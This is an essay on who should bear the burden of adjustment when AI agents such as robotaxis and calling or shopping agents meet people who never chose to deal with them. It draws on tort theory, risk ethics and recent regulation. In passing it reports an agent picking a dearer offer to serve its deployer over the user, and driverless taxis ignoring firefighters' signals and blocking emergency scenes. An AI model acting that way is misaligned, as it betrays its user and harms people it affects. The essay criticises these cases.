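# Who should adapt when AI agents meet people who never chose to deal with them

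## Who meets AI agents without choosing to, and what adjusting means

An AI agent is a system that uses artificial intelligence to act in the world toward a goal someone has given it. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, distinguish agents from chatbots by their ability to change things, such as by booking a trip rather than only suggesting an itinerary for a person to book. By that definition, a driverless taxi is an agent, and so is software that phones shops, sends email, buys goods or submits code.

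Agents of this kind now deal all day with people who did not ask for them. Google introduced Duplex, which holds phone conversations with local businesses, in 2018. In November 2026, Google Research's *How Google Duplex evolved to also call businesses for you in Gemini* described the same technology as part of the company's Gemini assistant. Meta launched a rival, Muse, in the United States on 8 September 2026, and it had reached 2.5 million downloads about two weeks later, according to *Meta is testing human callers behind its Muse AI agent, Reuters reports* (Stanciuc, 2026). The dispute is over who has to act differently when these encounters go badly, the agent and the company behind it or the people it meets.

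Four invented encounters give the range.

A fire engine turns into a narrow street blocked by an empty driverless taxi. A firefighter waves the taxi back, as she would any driver, then shouts. It doesn't move, so she runs over to look for a phone number on the door.

A man stands at a crossing without traffic lights. A driverless car slows down, and he looks for the driver's face, but the seat is empty. A strip of light on the windscreen turns turquoise. He doesn't know what this means, so he stays on the kerb while the car waits.

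An assistant at a hair salon is serving a customer at the till when the phone rings. The caller says it is an AI booking a Thursday haircut for someone. The booking takes four minutes because the AI keeps asking for a stylist who left in spring.

A woman sells knitting patterns from a website she runs. Visits triple in a month because shoppers' AI agents are reading every page to compare prices, but sales stay flat. Her hosting company moves her to a more expensive plan.

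### Who is who

All four are **third parties**: people or bodies that an AI agent affects or deals with, but that neither deployed it nor asked to use it. The term comes from agency law, the law of one person acting for another. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) quotes a definition of an agent as someone with the power "to create legal relations" between a principal and third parties, so a third party in the legal sense is somebody the agent does business with. That includes the salon assistant but not the man on the kerb. In robotics, *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?* (2026) calls people like him "Incidentally Copresent Persons", meaning that they share a space with a robot without having meant to. The broader definition of "third party" given above covers both.

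A **counterparty** is a third party on the other side of a call, message, sale, negotiation or code submission. The salon assistant is one. The pattern seller becomes one when an agent buys a pattern, but not when agents only read her pages.

A **principal** is someone whose instructions the agent should follow, and an agent can have several. Anthropic lists three for its model Claude: the company itself, the operators who build products on the model, and the end users. The **deployer** is the company or person that puts the agent to work and gains from it. Deployers are often principals too, but their interests can differ from the user's. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who wants an item for under $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and chooses the $450 offer because the deployer has a deal with that seller. So the AI's side of an encounter may include two parties who want different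 things. In other encounters no user is present, as with the empty taxi in front of the fire engine.

### Why the user's consent does not settle it

The customer who sent an agent to phone the salon accepted that agent's terms of service, but the salon assistant who answered had not agreed to anything. This gap is older than AI. Riedl and Desai quote the legal definition of agency from the Restatement, the standard American summary of the law. Under that definition, the principal and the agent must both agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf, but the third party's agreement is not required.

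Agency law makes up for this with protections such as ostensible authority and disclosure of the principal. Under ostensible authority, a principal may be bound by what an agent did if the principal's words or conduct led a third party to reasonably believe that the agent had authority. Disclosure lets the third party judge whether to do business with the principal. Riedl and Desai complain that computer science has neglected third parties, and argue that agents in online commerce should also have to disclose their principals. Both protections help people who are making a deal, but they do very little for a pedestrian or for a woman whose hosting bill has gone up.

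Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that the consent of the person who delegates a task cannot make an action legitimate when it changes someone else's circumstances. For example, a booking agent may cancel another passenger's travel, and access to a shared calendar does not give an agent authority to cancel a colleague's meeting. The two researchers also examined 63 public documents about agents, 46 of them research papers. Effects on third parties were clearly visible in 30, a way for anyone to challenge an action in one, and a way to recover from a bad action in two. They chose documents rich in technical detail and looked only at public ones, so the count may miss complaint routes that companies have, though the gap between 30 and one is wide. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) raises the question of whose consent should govern effects on bystanders but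 leaves it open.

Third parties may still have some obligation to adapt. Pedestrians never consented to cars either, but they look before they cross. Without third parties' consent, though, an agent's behaviour towards them can't be defended on the grounds that the user agreed to it. A user can accept a recorded call or a botched booking for himself, but not on behalf of the assistant who takes the call.

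### The parts of the burden

The **burden of adjustment** is the learning, waiting, signalling, repair or expense needed for an encounter to go well. It also includes avoiding an agent, which takes effort and sometimes loses a business customers. Arguments that treat the burden as a single thing tend to go wrong, because different people bear different parts of it.

People who meet AI agents without choosing to differ in how much they can learn in advance. Firefighters can learn on paid time and from written material. A project led by the Texas A&M Transportation Institute produced one guide to dealing with automated vehicles and another to recognising them. Business owners have to learn in a less organised way. Google's *Help protect against fraudulent calls and texts* tells them that they "need to understand the difference between trusted automated systems and scams", and adds that its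 own automated calls come from a designated set of numbers and begin by naming Google. The owner of a small website has to find out which visitors are agents and what can be done about them. Nobody trains pedestrians, and it is doubtful how much they would learn unaided. In the field study *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025), most passers-by walked past a street robot without noticing it for much of the time it was out. A car approaching a crossing attracts more attention, but pedestrians can notice it without learning what its signals mean.

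The user is usually the only one who doesn't have to wait. *Animated Public Furniture as an Interaction Mediator* (2026) describes an ethnography by Pelikan and colleagues in which bystanders did "accommodation work" for robots on the street: they stepped aside, changed pace or briefly gave way, and the robots got through. Each adjustment is tiny, but there are a great many of them and no one counts them. The asymmetry is even clearer on the phone. Bell (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf* that Muse can now sit on hold for its paying subscribers, so the user no longer waits at all, while the salon assistant and the customer at her till still do.

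The burden of signalling falls most heavily on the firefighter. Her waves, flares and cones only work if the driver understands them, and the US road safety regulator has told developers that driverless cars have failed to respond to some of these signals (NHTSA, 2026). The assistant signals by repeating herself or by wording a refusal so that software will register it. The website owner writes instructions for automated visitors, but these may have no effect.

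Repair means putting right what the agent got wrong. In Dallas, a deputy constable had to drive an empty Waymo taxi out of the way of emergency crews (DeLatte, 2026, *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*). The salon has to call the customer and is left with an empty chair on Thursday. Pedestrians seldom have anything to repair unless there is a collision. Shi and DiFranzo suspect that the operator keeps the efficiency gains while users and everyone else the agent affects share the work of proving errors. They inferred this from documents and had no data from affected people, but the constable and the salon would both fit the pattern.

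The financial cost falls mainly on the pattern seller. Stripe, a payments company that sells a wallet for agents, observes that online retail developed around people who browse, compare prices and type in card numbers. Visitors that read everything but rarely buy disrupt the finances of such a site. The salon's cost is less visible because it is part of wages. Google states on its help page that businesses can use its automated calls at no charge, but the salon still pays its staff for the four minutes spent on a call. Fire services have to spend hours on training.

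Adjusting can also mean avoiding the agent. A business that does not want Google's calls has to object, either in its profile settings or during a call, for example by saying "Please stop calling my business". To stop calls that map its phone menu, it must call a separate number and leave a voicemail, and after opting out it may still get occasional calls from Google's human staff. Google does not offer automated calls for customers in Nebraska and four other states, so a salon in Omaha gets none, while one across the river in Iowa can expect them until it objects. Refusing also depends on knowing that an AI system is involved, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that the recipient of an agent's email may not know this.

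### Three questions that people run together

People often answer one of these questions and take the other two as settled: who should change their behaviour, who should pay for the change, and who is to blame when it fails.

The taxi in the narrow street shows that who should adapt, who should pay and who is at fault are separate questions. Perhaps the firefighter should learn to move the taxi, because she is there and the company's staff are not. That doesn't mean her department should pay for the lesson, since the company or the state could, or that she is at fault if she fumbles with the door. A firefighter who knows how to move the car also reaches the fire sooner, whoever is at fault. It is therefore a mistake, and just as common a one, to conclude that she shouldn't have to learn anything because the company is to blame.

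California will penalise robotaxi companies whose vehicles block first responders for more than 30 minutes, according to Moon (2026), in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*. The rule holds the company financially responsible, but a fine does not move the vehicle, and someone on the street still has to act in the first half hour. Nor does the fine by itself compensate the people who waited.

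Riedl and Desai note that the law disciplines human agents by making them liable, with financial and even criminal penalties, but cannot discipline software this way. A company or a person therefore has to take the blame for whatever an AI agent does.

### How the four groups differ

The same request can be fair to one group and absurd for another. It is fair to ask website owners to read a page of instructions, since they can do it over a weekend, but absurd to ask this of a pedestrian halfway across a road.

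| Group | Can they avoid the encounter? | Time to react | Legal authority | Bargaining power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters | No, the emergency decides where they go | Seconds to minutes | High: they can give orders at a scene | Considerable, through cities and regulators |
| Pedestrians | Barely, short of changing their route | Seconds | Some rights of way, no power to command | Almost none individually |
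| Shop clerks | Yes, by hanging up, if the employer allows it | A minute or so | They can refuse, within the employer's rules | Small alone, larger when many refuse |
| Small website owners | Partly, if they can tell agents from people | Days or weeks | They set terms for their own site | Weak against large companies |

The firefighter has the most authority but the least time to use it. Her authority also depends partly on the threat of punishment. NHTSA points out that human drivers who impede responders face fines and even jail, but an empty taxi has no driver for those penalties to deter.

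Clerks are in a stronger position than they may seem. TechSpot's *Google's Gemini can now call businesses for you* (2026) reports that businesses began hanging up once they realised the caller was Muse, and that Meta then tried human contractors for some of the calls. Thousands of small, uncoordinated refusals pushed Meta to adjust. But a clerk who hangs up may lose the salon a booking that its owner might have wanted. The pattern seller can refuse too, but the agent's maker loses almost nothing when she does. Amazon, by contrast, has been able to sue the maker of a shopping agent.

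### Remedies and views

People who want these encounters to go better mostly propose some mix of three remedies.

**Interface conventions** are signals or procedures that designers create for interacting with machines. They work once people have learned them and machines are built to use them. The turquoise light is an example of an external human-machine interface (eHMI), which uses lights, text or sounds to signal to people outside a vehicle what it is doing.

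**Emergency overrides** let an authorised person stop, move or redirect an AI system that belongs to somebody else. For example, a firefighter might take the wheel of an automated vehicle herself or give orders through remote assistance (staff who advise or direct the vehicle from a distance). She might also have her department issue an emergency geofence, an electronic order for automated vehicles to leave or avoid a marked area.

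**Recognition of ordinary signals** means the agent understands the signs people already use with each other, such as a raised hand, a shouted "stop", a flare or a plain refusal. The taxi would back up when the firefighter waved, and an agent would not contact the salon again after being told once not to call.

The remedies can coexist, and the disagreement is largely about which should be the default and who should do the remaining adjusting. One view is that AI should fit in with how people already behave, so that third parties don't have to learn anything new. Another is that people and cities should do some of the adjusting, at least where they can do it with less effort or expense than the machine's makers. A third is that developers should build to a shared standard and the public should learn it.

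## The view that AI should fit in with how people already behave

According to the first view, an AI agent should fit in with the people around it, and its deployer should do whatever work that takes. Third parties still have to do something. Drivers already ease off to let another car join a motorway, and they can reasonably be expected to do the same for a driverless car. The view works best as a limit, which is that nobody should have to do more for a machine than for a competent person doing the same job. The firefighter would have to wave at a human driver who blocked her street, so she may have to wave at the driverless taxi too, but she shouldn't have to look for a phone number on its door.

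### Four arguments for the limit

The argument from consent starts with the gap between users, who agreed to an agent's terms, and the people it meets, who didn't.

1. Dealing with an unfamiliar machine costs people something, such as time, attention or safety.
2. Nobody should make others bear a cost for his own purposes without their consent, unless he has a good justification.
3. Third parties have not consented to AI agents, and neither users nor deployers can consent for them.
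4. So, unless the deployer has a good justification, it should build and run the agent in a way that spares third parties the cost.

Without the "unless", a single objector could keep every driverless car off the road. The exception lets a company reply that its cars save lives, and the dispute is then about whether that is enough justification. Under this argument, the company still has to justify the burden it places on the firefighter, while she doesn't have to justify her reluctance to learn its procedures.

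A second argument looks at who gains.

1. The deployer chooses to put the agent among other people and profits from doing so.
2. That choice creates costs and risks for people who get little or nothing out of the encounter.
3. Whoever takes the gain from a risky activity should also carry the cost of protecting others from it.
4. So the deployer should carry the burden of adjustment.

The third premise has a history in the law of enterprise liability, under which a business pays for the accidents typical of its activity even if nobody was careless. Keating writes in *The Idea of Fairness in the Law of Enterprise Liability* that judges largely defend this rule on grounds of fairness, although the most ambitious scholarship on it is economic. In *Distributive and Corrective Justice*, Keating (2000) wanted the law of accidents to give more weight to how the burdens and benefits of risky activities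 are divided. The second premise is weaker, because pedestrians gain if driverless cars hit fewer of them, and the salon gains a booking. The argument also mostly settles who should pay and leaves open who should adapt.

The argument from ordinary signals is more practical.

1. A raised hand, a shout or a plain refusal already works between strangers, and small children and foreign visitors can use all of them.
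2. New signals need teaching, and nobody can teach everyone who might meet an agent, least of all young children, visitors and some disabled people.
3. A developer can teach its software once and copy the result to every vehicle or every call.
4. So the developer should teach the software instead of the public.

The third premise makes this argument persuasive. The British government's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026) lists learning shared across a whole fleet among the abilities that respondents associated only with automated vehicles. Pedestrians have no equivalent. But the argument is about effort, so its conclusion fails if software turns out to be very bad at reading gestures. Ordinary signals don't reach everyone either, since blind pedestrians can't see a driver nod.

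Finally, there is an argument from the role that the machine takes over.

1. Some jobs carry duties to outsiders. A driver, for example, must make way for a fire engine and obey a police officer directing traffic.
2. Outsiders rely on those duties without checking who is doing the job.
3. A driverless car does the driver's job.
4. So the duties remain, and the company that removed the driver must make sure the car fulfils them.

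Some machines take on few of the duties of the workers they replace. A vending machine does part of a shop assistant's work, and nobody expects it to answer questions about the products. But customers choose to use a vending machine and can go to a shop instead. The duties that most plausibly carry over to machines are those that protect people outside the transaction, who have no such choice. The argument also applies to the phone call at the salon. A human assistant booking a haircut for her boss would say whom she was calling for and would take no for an answer. Anthropic relies on a similar idea when it asks Claude to act as a conscientious professional would in its place.

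### Fletcher on one-sided risk

Everyone puts other people at some risk, so the argument from gain needs a way to tell which risks call for compensation. The American legal scholar George Fletcher proposed one in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972). He held that injured people have a right to compensation when the harm came from a nonreciprocal risk, meaning one "greater in degree and different in order" from any that the victim imposes in return. Two pilots flying near each other create the same danger of a collision, so neither owes the other compensation unless one flies carelessly. But a family in a house below would be owed compensation if a plane fell on them, because they pose no similar risk to the pilots.

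This view rests on a principle of equal security, which gives everyone a right to roughly the same protection from risk. People must put up with the background risks they all impose on each other, but they can claim compensation for harm from anything beyond that. Fletcher contrasted this with an approach that weighs a risk's costs and benefits for society and gives the victim nothing if the benefits are larger. He asked why streetcar passengers and the lumber industry should prosper at the expense of innocent victims. He also opposed scholars who would place losses on the cheapest cost avoider, the party able to prevent a harm at the lowest total cost. Fletcher (1986) later described his own approach as Kantian and the cost-benefit approach as utilitarian.

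One of his examples applies especially well to newcomers. In the nineteenth-century English case *Rylands v. Fletcher*, water from a man's new reservoir broke into an abandoned shaft and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The owner was entitled to build the reservoir, but he had to pay for the damage. As Fletcher explains it, the reservoir exposed miners to a danger that they weren't used to and wouldn't have accepted as part of their way of life. In textile country, where there were mills, dams and other reservoirs, the risk would have been mutual and the owner wouldn't have had to pay.

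A car can kill the man on the kerb, while the worst he can normally do to the car is make it brake hard. Fletcher counted motoring as a nonreciprocal risk to pedestrians long before there were driverless cars. Removing the driver makes the relationship more lopsided, because an empty taxi has nobody inside for the pedestrian to endanger. It doesn't help the company much to say that its cars are safer than human drivers. That makes the risk smaller, but Fletcher compares the risk the car poses to the pedestrian with the risk the pedestrian poses to the car, not with the risk a human driver would have posed. Between a driverless car and the other cars around it, though, the risk looks mutual, as in textile country.

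Fletcher's theory is about who pays for harm, so it doesn't by itself show that the AI should adapt. He discusses a ship's captain who kept his vessel tied to another man's dock during a two-day storm because sailing would have been foolhardy. The captain had acted reasonably, but the court still made the ship's owner pay for the $500 of damage the ship did to the dock. By the same reasoning, a robotaxi company might leave its cars as they are and pay for the harm they cause. But Fletcher treats compensation as a "surrogate" for the security that people were entitled to and lost. A pedestrian would rather have the security, so paying afterwards is second best when the company can provide that security by making its cars easier to deal with.

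Fletcher had doubts about his own test. He could say that the risk from a neighbour's cat offsets the risk from your dog, but he wasn't sure how to treat a driver and a cyclist. He also wondered how many people must take part in an activity before its risks count as shared. Both doubts apply to robotaxis. A woman who rode in one this morning and is walking home tonight has imposed on others the same risk that she now faces, and in a city where half the people ride, it is unclear whether the other half can still complain.

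The theory is weaker for the salon, where the harm is a few lost minutes. Salons make and receive calls all day, and they and their callers normally tolerate wasting a little of each other's time. But a person who phones ten salons has to spend his own time on every call, which limits how much of theirs he can waste, and sending an agent removes that limit.

### Hansson on new risks without consent

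A critic of the consent argument can point out that people constantly impose new risks on each other without asking, for example by buying a car, lighting a wood stove or getting a large dog. If all of this needed everyone's agreement, very little would change, so it seems arbitrary to require the makers of driverless cars to get consent.

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson accepts the critic's premise. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) observes that if actual consent were the rule, you could forbid anyone to drive in your town and they could forbid you to heat your house with coal, until everyone had blocked everyone else. He still starts from a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk through other people's actions, meaning a right that holds unless something overrides it, and then asks what could override it.

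Hansson develops his rule by testing simpler ones and fixing their faults. If a risk were acceptable whenever the benefits to anyone outweighed it, a company could endanger one person to enrich another. If the benefit had to go to the person at risk, nearly all traffic would stop, because a stranger's car journey does nothing for the people he drives past. Hansson therefore allows exchanges in which you may expose me to your driving if I may expose you to mine, provided that we both come out ahead. He then extends this from like-for-like swaps to a whole social system of risk-taking, so that somebody who lives beside a factory whose product she never uses may benefit in return from a product made beside someone else's home. But a society could still meet this condition while placing nearly all the danger on its lower class, as long as they were slightly better off than they would be outside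 society. So his final rule permits exposing a person to risk only as "part of an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

The like-for-like exchange doesn't fit driverless taxis very well, since the man on the kerb can't run a fleet of his own in return. The final rule may fit. *Automated vehicles* cites research by the robotaxi company Waymo, which found that over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, its cars had 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers. If driverless cars elsewhere do as well, the man on the kerb benefits even if he never rides in one. The firefighter's case is harder, because fewer pedestrian injuries don't help her get her engine down the street. Hansson's rule requires reasons that justify the risk to each person exposed to it, so an overall benefit to the city isn't enough.

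Hansson later proposed, in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (2018), sorting people by whether they are exposed to a risk, benefit from it or decide about it, and then looking for troubling combinations of these roles. A robotaxi company decides and benefits, while pedestrians are exposed and may benefit but don't decide. Fire crews can at least argue their case through the city.

So the best reply to the critic is that people may impose new risks without consent, but only on fair terms. This is weaker than the conclusion the consent argument seemed to support. Hansson called his rule preliminary, and a deployer could perhaps satisfy it by paying for training and compensating people for delays. Firefighters would then still do some of the learning, but the rule does not allow a deployer to leave it to them without giving them something in return.

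### The letter of July 2026

The bluntest official statement of this view is a letter about driverless cars interfering with emergency crews, which Jonathan Morrison, the head of the US road safety regulator NHTSA, sent to the cars' developers on 8 July 2026. He called the cars' failure to detect and respond properly to emergency scenes a "functional insufficiency", a safety engineering term for a system that is unsafe because its design is inadequate, even though nothing in it has broken. On that description, a company can't blame the problem on a glitch, still less on a firefighter who didn't know how to move the car.

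Morrison also denied that emergency scenes are "edge cases", the engineers' term for rare situations. Developers can reasonably leave a true edge case for later and rely on whoever is nearby to cope in the meantime. A fire in the road is rare for any one driver, but a fleet that works all day in a large city will keep coming across fires. People know without training to stay back from a burning building, and Morrison counted smoke and fire among the "basic safety conditions" that cars had failed to recognise.

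His argument works only if a driverless car inherits the duties of the human driver it replaces. He goes straight from the fact that human drivers are penalized for getting in the way to the claim that a driverless car doing the same is no "minor software anomaly". He asks nothing of the crews, neither training nor new signals, and writes that the technology must support them and "get out of the way".

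The letter has little legal force. *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026) points out that it is a call to action that names no company and sets no performance standard. According to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses*, NHTSA had opened no safety investigation, and it was unclear how the agency would punish companies for conduct that would get a human driver fined. NHTSA has started work on performance standards. It is also updating its voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on emergency crews, and will take comments until 31 July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

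Morrison leaves the solution to the companies. Axios expects them either to improve the technology or to hire more remote staff who can move a car quickly. More remote staff would clear the street sooner, but the cars would be no better at interpreting a wave. The letter therefore strongly supports the claim that companies should adjust, but gives less support to the claim that their cars should learn to read people.

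### The careful driver as a standard

British law sets its test before a vehicle reaches the road. Section 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which the official online text still lists as not in force, requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and roads in Great Britain safer with them than without them. The government considers the first standard higher than that of the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or careless. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents supported a "competent and careful" standard and 39% opposed it, some because they wanted a more demanding one.

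However, an automated car can be safe without fitting in. One that stops whenever it is unsure could have an excellent collision record and still block a fire engine. The ten draft principles in *Automated vehicles* partly address this problem. Under these principles, vehicles should behave in ways that other road users understand, show consideration around children, older adults and disabled people, and respond safely to instructions from emergency services. The draft also warns against "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", which is close to Hansson's demand for fairness. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026).

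Article 6 of the *Convention on Road Traffic*, a 1968 United Nations treaty, requires road users to "promptly obey" authorised officials who are directing traffic, even where their instructions contradict signs, lights or traffic rules. If a driverless car takes on the driver's duties, it must obey these officials too. The officials, in turn, must be easy to identify from a distance, by day and by night. The article covers only authorised officials, so whether it applies to a particular firefighter depends on national law.

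The newest rules also use human drivers as the standard. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulations for automated driving, which require automated systems to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One of them, a draft UN Regulation, will fail if more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object within six months of 30 July 2026, when the United Nations (2026) notified them.

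Two British proposals for the accompanying guidance, both summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), show where the difficulties lie. The first defines unreasonable disruption to traffic, and it would count as normal interaction the need for other road users to adapt their speed when an automated vehicle joins from a ramp or waits to turn. This is almost exactly the limit set under the first view. The second would have automated driving systems detect and respond to instructions from "road safety agents", such as an order to pull over or move out of the way. But manufacturers could also meet the requirement through remote intervention, or by letting the agent drive the vehicle. If a firefighter has to climb in and drive, she is doing more than she would for a competent human driver, which is the kind of extra work the first view is meant to spare her.

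### Ambiguous signals and bad habits

Ordinary signals can mislead people as well as machines. Fletcher describes a case, *Smith v. Lampe*, in which a man heard a tug heading for the shore in dense fog and honked his horn to warn it off. The tug's captain, who was expecting a prearranged signal to guide him into port, mistook the honking for that signal, steered towards the sound and ran aground. Gestures also vary from place to place, and the *Convention on Road Traffic* only recommends that states treat an official's raised arm as a signal to stop. The objection is that it's unwise to make a machine depend on signals that people misread even after a lifetime of practice.

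Fletcher's treatment of the case suggests a reply. The man with the horn was excused because nobody could fairly expect him to know every possible meaning of a honk in the fog. A robotaxi company, by contrast, chooses its cities and can spend months studying how police and firefighters there direct traffic. Fletcher notes that people who take up blasting or crop dusting can seldom plead ignorance, since they usually do so voluntarily and know the typical dangers. The British draft would have developers take account of the territory where a vehicle will operate. Another British proposal for the UN guidance would have manufacturers explain how they apply the human standard in light of "national specificities", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026).

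Some signals will stay unclear however much a company studies them. A human driver who can't tell what a firefighter wants will back up a little and see whether she keeps waving, and a self-driving car could do the same. Uniforms and flashing lights help distinguish her from a prankster. But the fire engine has to wait while the car checks, so a developer can't resolve every doubt by making the car more cautious.

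The last objection is that people are poor models. Human error contributed to 88% of recorded collisions on British roads in 2020, according to government figures in *Automated vehicles*. A car that learned to fit in by copying drivers might learn to speed and to creep through stop signs. The draft principles deal with this by stating that any data developers use from human drivers should sufficiently represent drivers who are unimpaired and undistracted and who follow the rules.

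That filter could remove too much. British drivers often flash their headlights to let someone else go first, although the Highway Code tells them to flash only to show that they are there. A car trained only on correct driving might not know what the flash means. The solution is to teach the car to understand the habit without adopting it. The car can learn that a flash usually means "after you" and check that the other driver is stopping, but never flash its own headlights to give way.

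But fitting in sometimes conflicts with driving well. On a road with a limit of 30 where everyone does 38, a car that keeps to the limit will annoy the people behind it. One respondent to the British government warned that overcautious automated vehicles could provoke more aggressive driving. In such cases, people who hold this view have to put safety ahead of smoothness, and other drivers will have to slow down. Those drivers don't have to learn anything new for the car's sake, because the limit already applied to them.

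## The view that people and cities should do some of the adjusting

According to the second view, third parties should sometimes adapt to AI agents, even if that means doing more for a machine than for a competent person. Somebody has to adjust, and adjusting may be a hundred times harder for one side than for the other. If firefighters can learn in an afternoon how to move a stuck driverless taxi, and engineers need three more years to make it respond to a hand signal, it seems perverse to leave streets blocked until then on principle.

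The view applies to streets as well as people. In 2016 Andrew Ng and Yuanqing Lin, who then worked on AI at the Chinese company Baidu, asked in Wired for "modest changes" to roads. According to Highways Magazine, they thought it wasn't feasible to make driverless cars drive like humans, and they listed things the cars did badly, such as reading a construction worker's hand gestures or seeing the colour of a traffic light with the sun behind it. *Rodney Brooks on Pedestrian Interaction, Andrew Ng on Infrastructure* points out that the press made the essay sound more demanding about roads than it was. Clearer roads would also help human drivers, so a city might want some of these changes even without driverless cars.

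### Harm that runs both ways

The main idea behind this view comes from the economist Ronald Coase. In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), he considered a factory whose smoke bothers its neighbours. Coase thought the usual question, how to restrain the factory, was the wrong one, because restraining it harms its owner. Harm of this kind is reciprocal, so the law can't spare one side without imposing something on the other. He wrote, "The problem is to avoid the more serious harm" (quoted in Fraser Institute, *Resolving Disputes*, 2023).

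A driverless taxi that blocks a fire engine harms the people waiting for the engine. But keeping such taxis off the streets would harm their passengers and anyone hit by a human driver as a result. So the fact that firefighters were there first isn't enough to decide who should adapt.

Fletcher used "reciprocal" differently, for risks that two people impose on each other about equally. The conflict between a car and a pedestrian is reciprocal in Coase's sense but not in Fletcher's, so people who quote one against the other are often arguing about different things.

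Coase's main example is a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbour's unfenced land. A strip of that land yields a crop worth $12 and costs $10 to farm, so the farmer clears $2. The cattle trample $3 worth of the crop. If the rancher is liable, he owes the farmer $3, and both men do better if he instead pays the farmer between $2 and $3 to leave the strip unplanted. The farmer then changes his behaviour, even though he is the injured party. If the rancher isn't liable, the farmer would lose $1 by planting, so he leaves the strip unplanted anyway. The land is used the same way under both rules, but the farmer is paid only if the rancher is liable.

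Coase knew that this depends on bargaining being free, which he called a very unrealistic assumption. People have to find each other, negotiate, write a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. The rancher has to bargain with only one neighbour, but a robotaxi company would have to bargain with perhaps a million people, and a firefighter can't negotiate with it while a house burns. When bargaining costs too much, the initial legal rule tends to stay in place, even if it makes the wrong side adapt.

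Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, considered which rule to choose in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). The aim, as Coleman (2005) summarises it in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, is to minimise the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. Some accidents aren't worth preventing, because prevention would cost more than the harm. Where prevention is worthwhile, it should fall to the party that can do it at the lowest cost, the "cheapest cost avoider", whether or not that party started the trouble. This may well be a pedestrian who can avoid a collision just by looking up from his phone.

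Neither Coase nor Calabresi settles who should pay. For Coase, if bargaining is free, the outcome is equally efficient whoever pays. Calabresi comes closer, since the usual purpose of identifying the cheapest cost avoider is to make that party liable and so give it a reason to take care. But a fire crew already has a strong reason to reach the fire, so the company can pay for the crew to learn even if the crew is the cheapest cost avoider.

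Calabresi also treated fairness as a separate test. Coleman complains that Calabresi never made clear whether fairness was a goal to balance against savings or a limit on pursuing them. If fairness is only one goal among others, a large enough saving could justify putting the burden on the man on the kerb, but if it is a limit, he shouldn't have to bear some burdens however much money that would save.

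### When training is cheaper than software

Suppose, to compare costs with invented figures, that a company can teach its fleet's software to read hand signals for a one-time cost of $20 million, or cities can train emergency crews to deal with cars that can't read them. If each city has 1,000 responders who need two hours of training a year at $60 an hour, the training costs each city $120,000 a year, or $600,000 over five years.

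Five years of training costs $12 million if the fleet operates in 20 cities and $30 million if it operates in 50. Training is cheaper than the software up to about 33 cities. Coase's rancher faces the same kind of choice. A fence costs him $9 a year, which is worth it for four steers that would trample $10 of crops but not for three that would trample $6.

So far the example assumes that both methods always work. Suppose instead that in each city a driverless car gets in a crew's way 500 times over five years, and that each failure to clear it promptly costs $10,000 in delay and damage. If trained crews fail 10% of the time, that adds $500,000 per city. Software adds $200,000 if it fails 4% of the time and $800,000 if it fails 16% of the time.

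| Invented five-year costs | 20 cities | 50 cities | Software becomes cheaper above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, ignoring failures | $12 million | $30 million | – |
| Software, ignoring failures | $20 million | $20 million | 33 cities |
| Training, with 10% failures | $22 million | $55 million | – |
| Software, with 4% failures | $24 million | $30 million | 22 cities |
| Software, with 16% failures | $36 million | $60 million | 67 cities |

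Training and software cost the same at 20 ÷ (0.6 + *d*) cities, where *d* is how much more failures cost per city under training than under software, in millions of dollars over the five years. If failures cost at least $600,000 more per city under software than under training, *d* is −0.6 or lower, and software never becomes cheaper.

For a fleet in 50 cities, then, the answer depends on how often the software fails, and a company has an obvious motive to underestimate that before launch. It also depends on how much a failure costs. If crews learn to step in when the better software fails, and their failures are independent of the software's, both fail only 0.4% of the time. Adding training to the better software would then prevent 18 failures per city for $600,000, which is worth it if a failure costs more than about $33,000. If one failure in 300 killed someone, and a life were valued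 at $10 million, the deaths alone would bring the average cost to that figure, though it seems high for a blocked street. Where lives are at stake, it can make sense to both improve the software and train crews.

The crossing point also depends on other assumptions. Over ten years, ignoring failures, it falls to about 17 cities, because the company buys the software once while the cities have to keep training. If five companies each had to spend $20 million and one course covered all their cars, it would rise to about 167 cities.

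A company that counts only its own costs will prefer training whether it takes place in 50 cities or 500, because the cities pay for it. If the company had to pay for the training as well as the losses from failures, it would have a reason to choose whichever option was cheaper overall. Efficiency therefore has some bearing on who should pay.

### Ng, Brooks and the pogo stick

In March 2018 an experimental Uber car in Arizona killed a woman walking a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. Months later a reporter for The Verge asked Ng, whose fund had invested in a driverless car company, whether the cars could cope with a pedestrian on a pogo stick. Ng thought many could if the pogo stick was in a crosswalk, but that bouncing on one in the middle of a highway would be really dangerous. He said developers should work with the government "to ask people to be lawful and considerate"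 rather than build AI for the pogo stick problem.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected strongly in *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars*. He said he didn't believe Ng had said any of this and attributed it to a "Professor Confused". Driverless cars were supposed to end traffic deaths, he wrote, but now they would do so only if everybody else retrained. He sarcastically suggested that the government make drunk driving illegal and then ask everyone to obey. He argued that if everyone's behaviour could be changed, it should be changed at once to save the 35,000 people who die on American roads each year.

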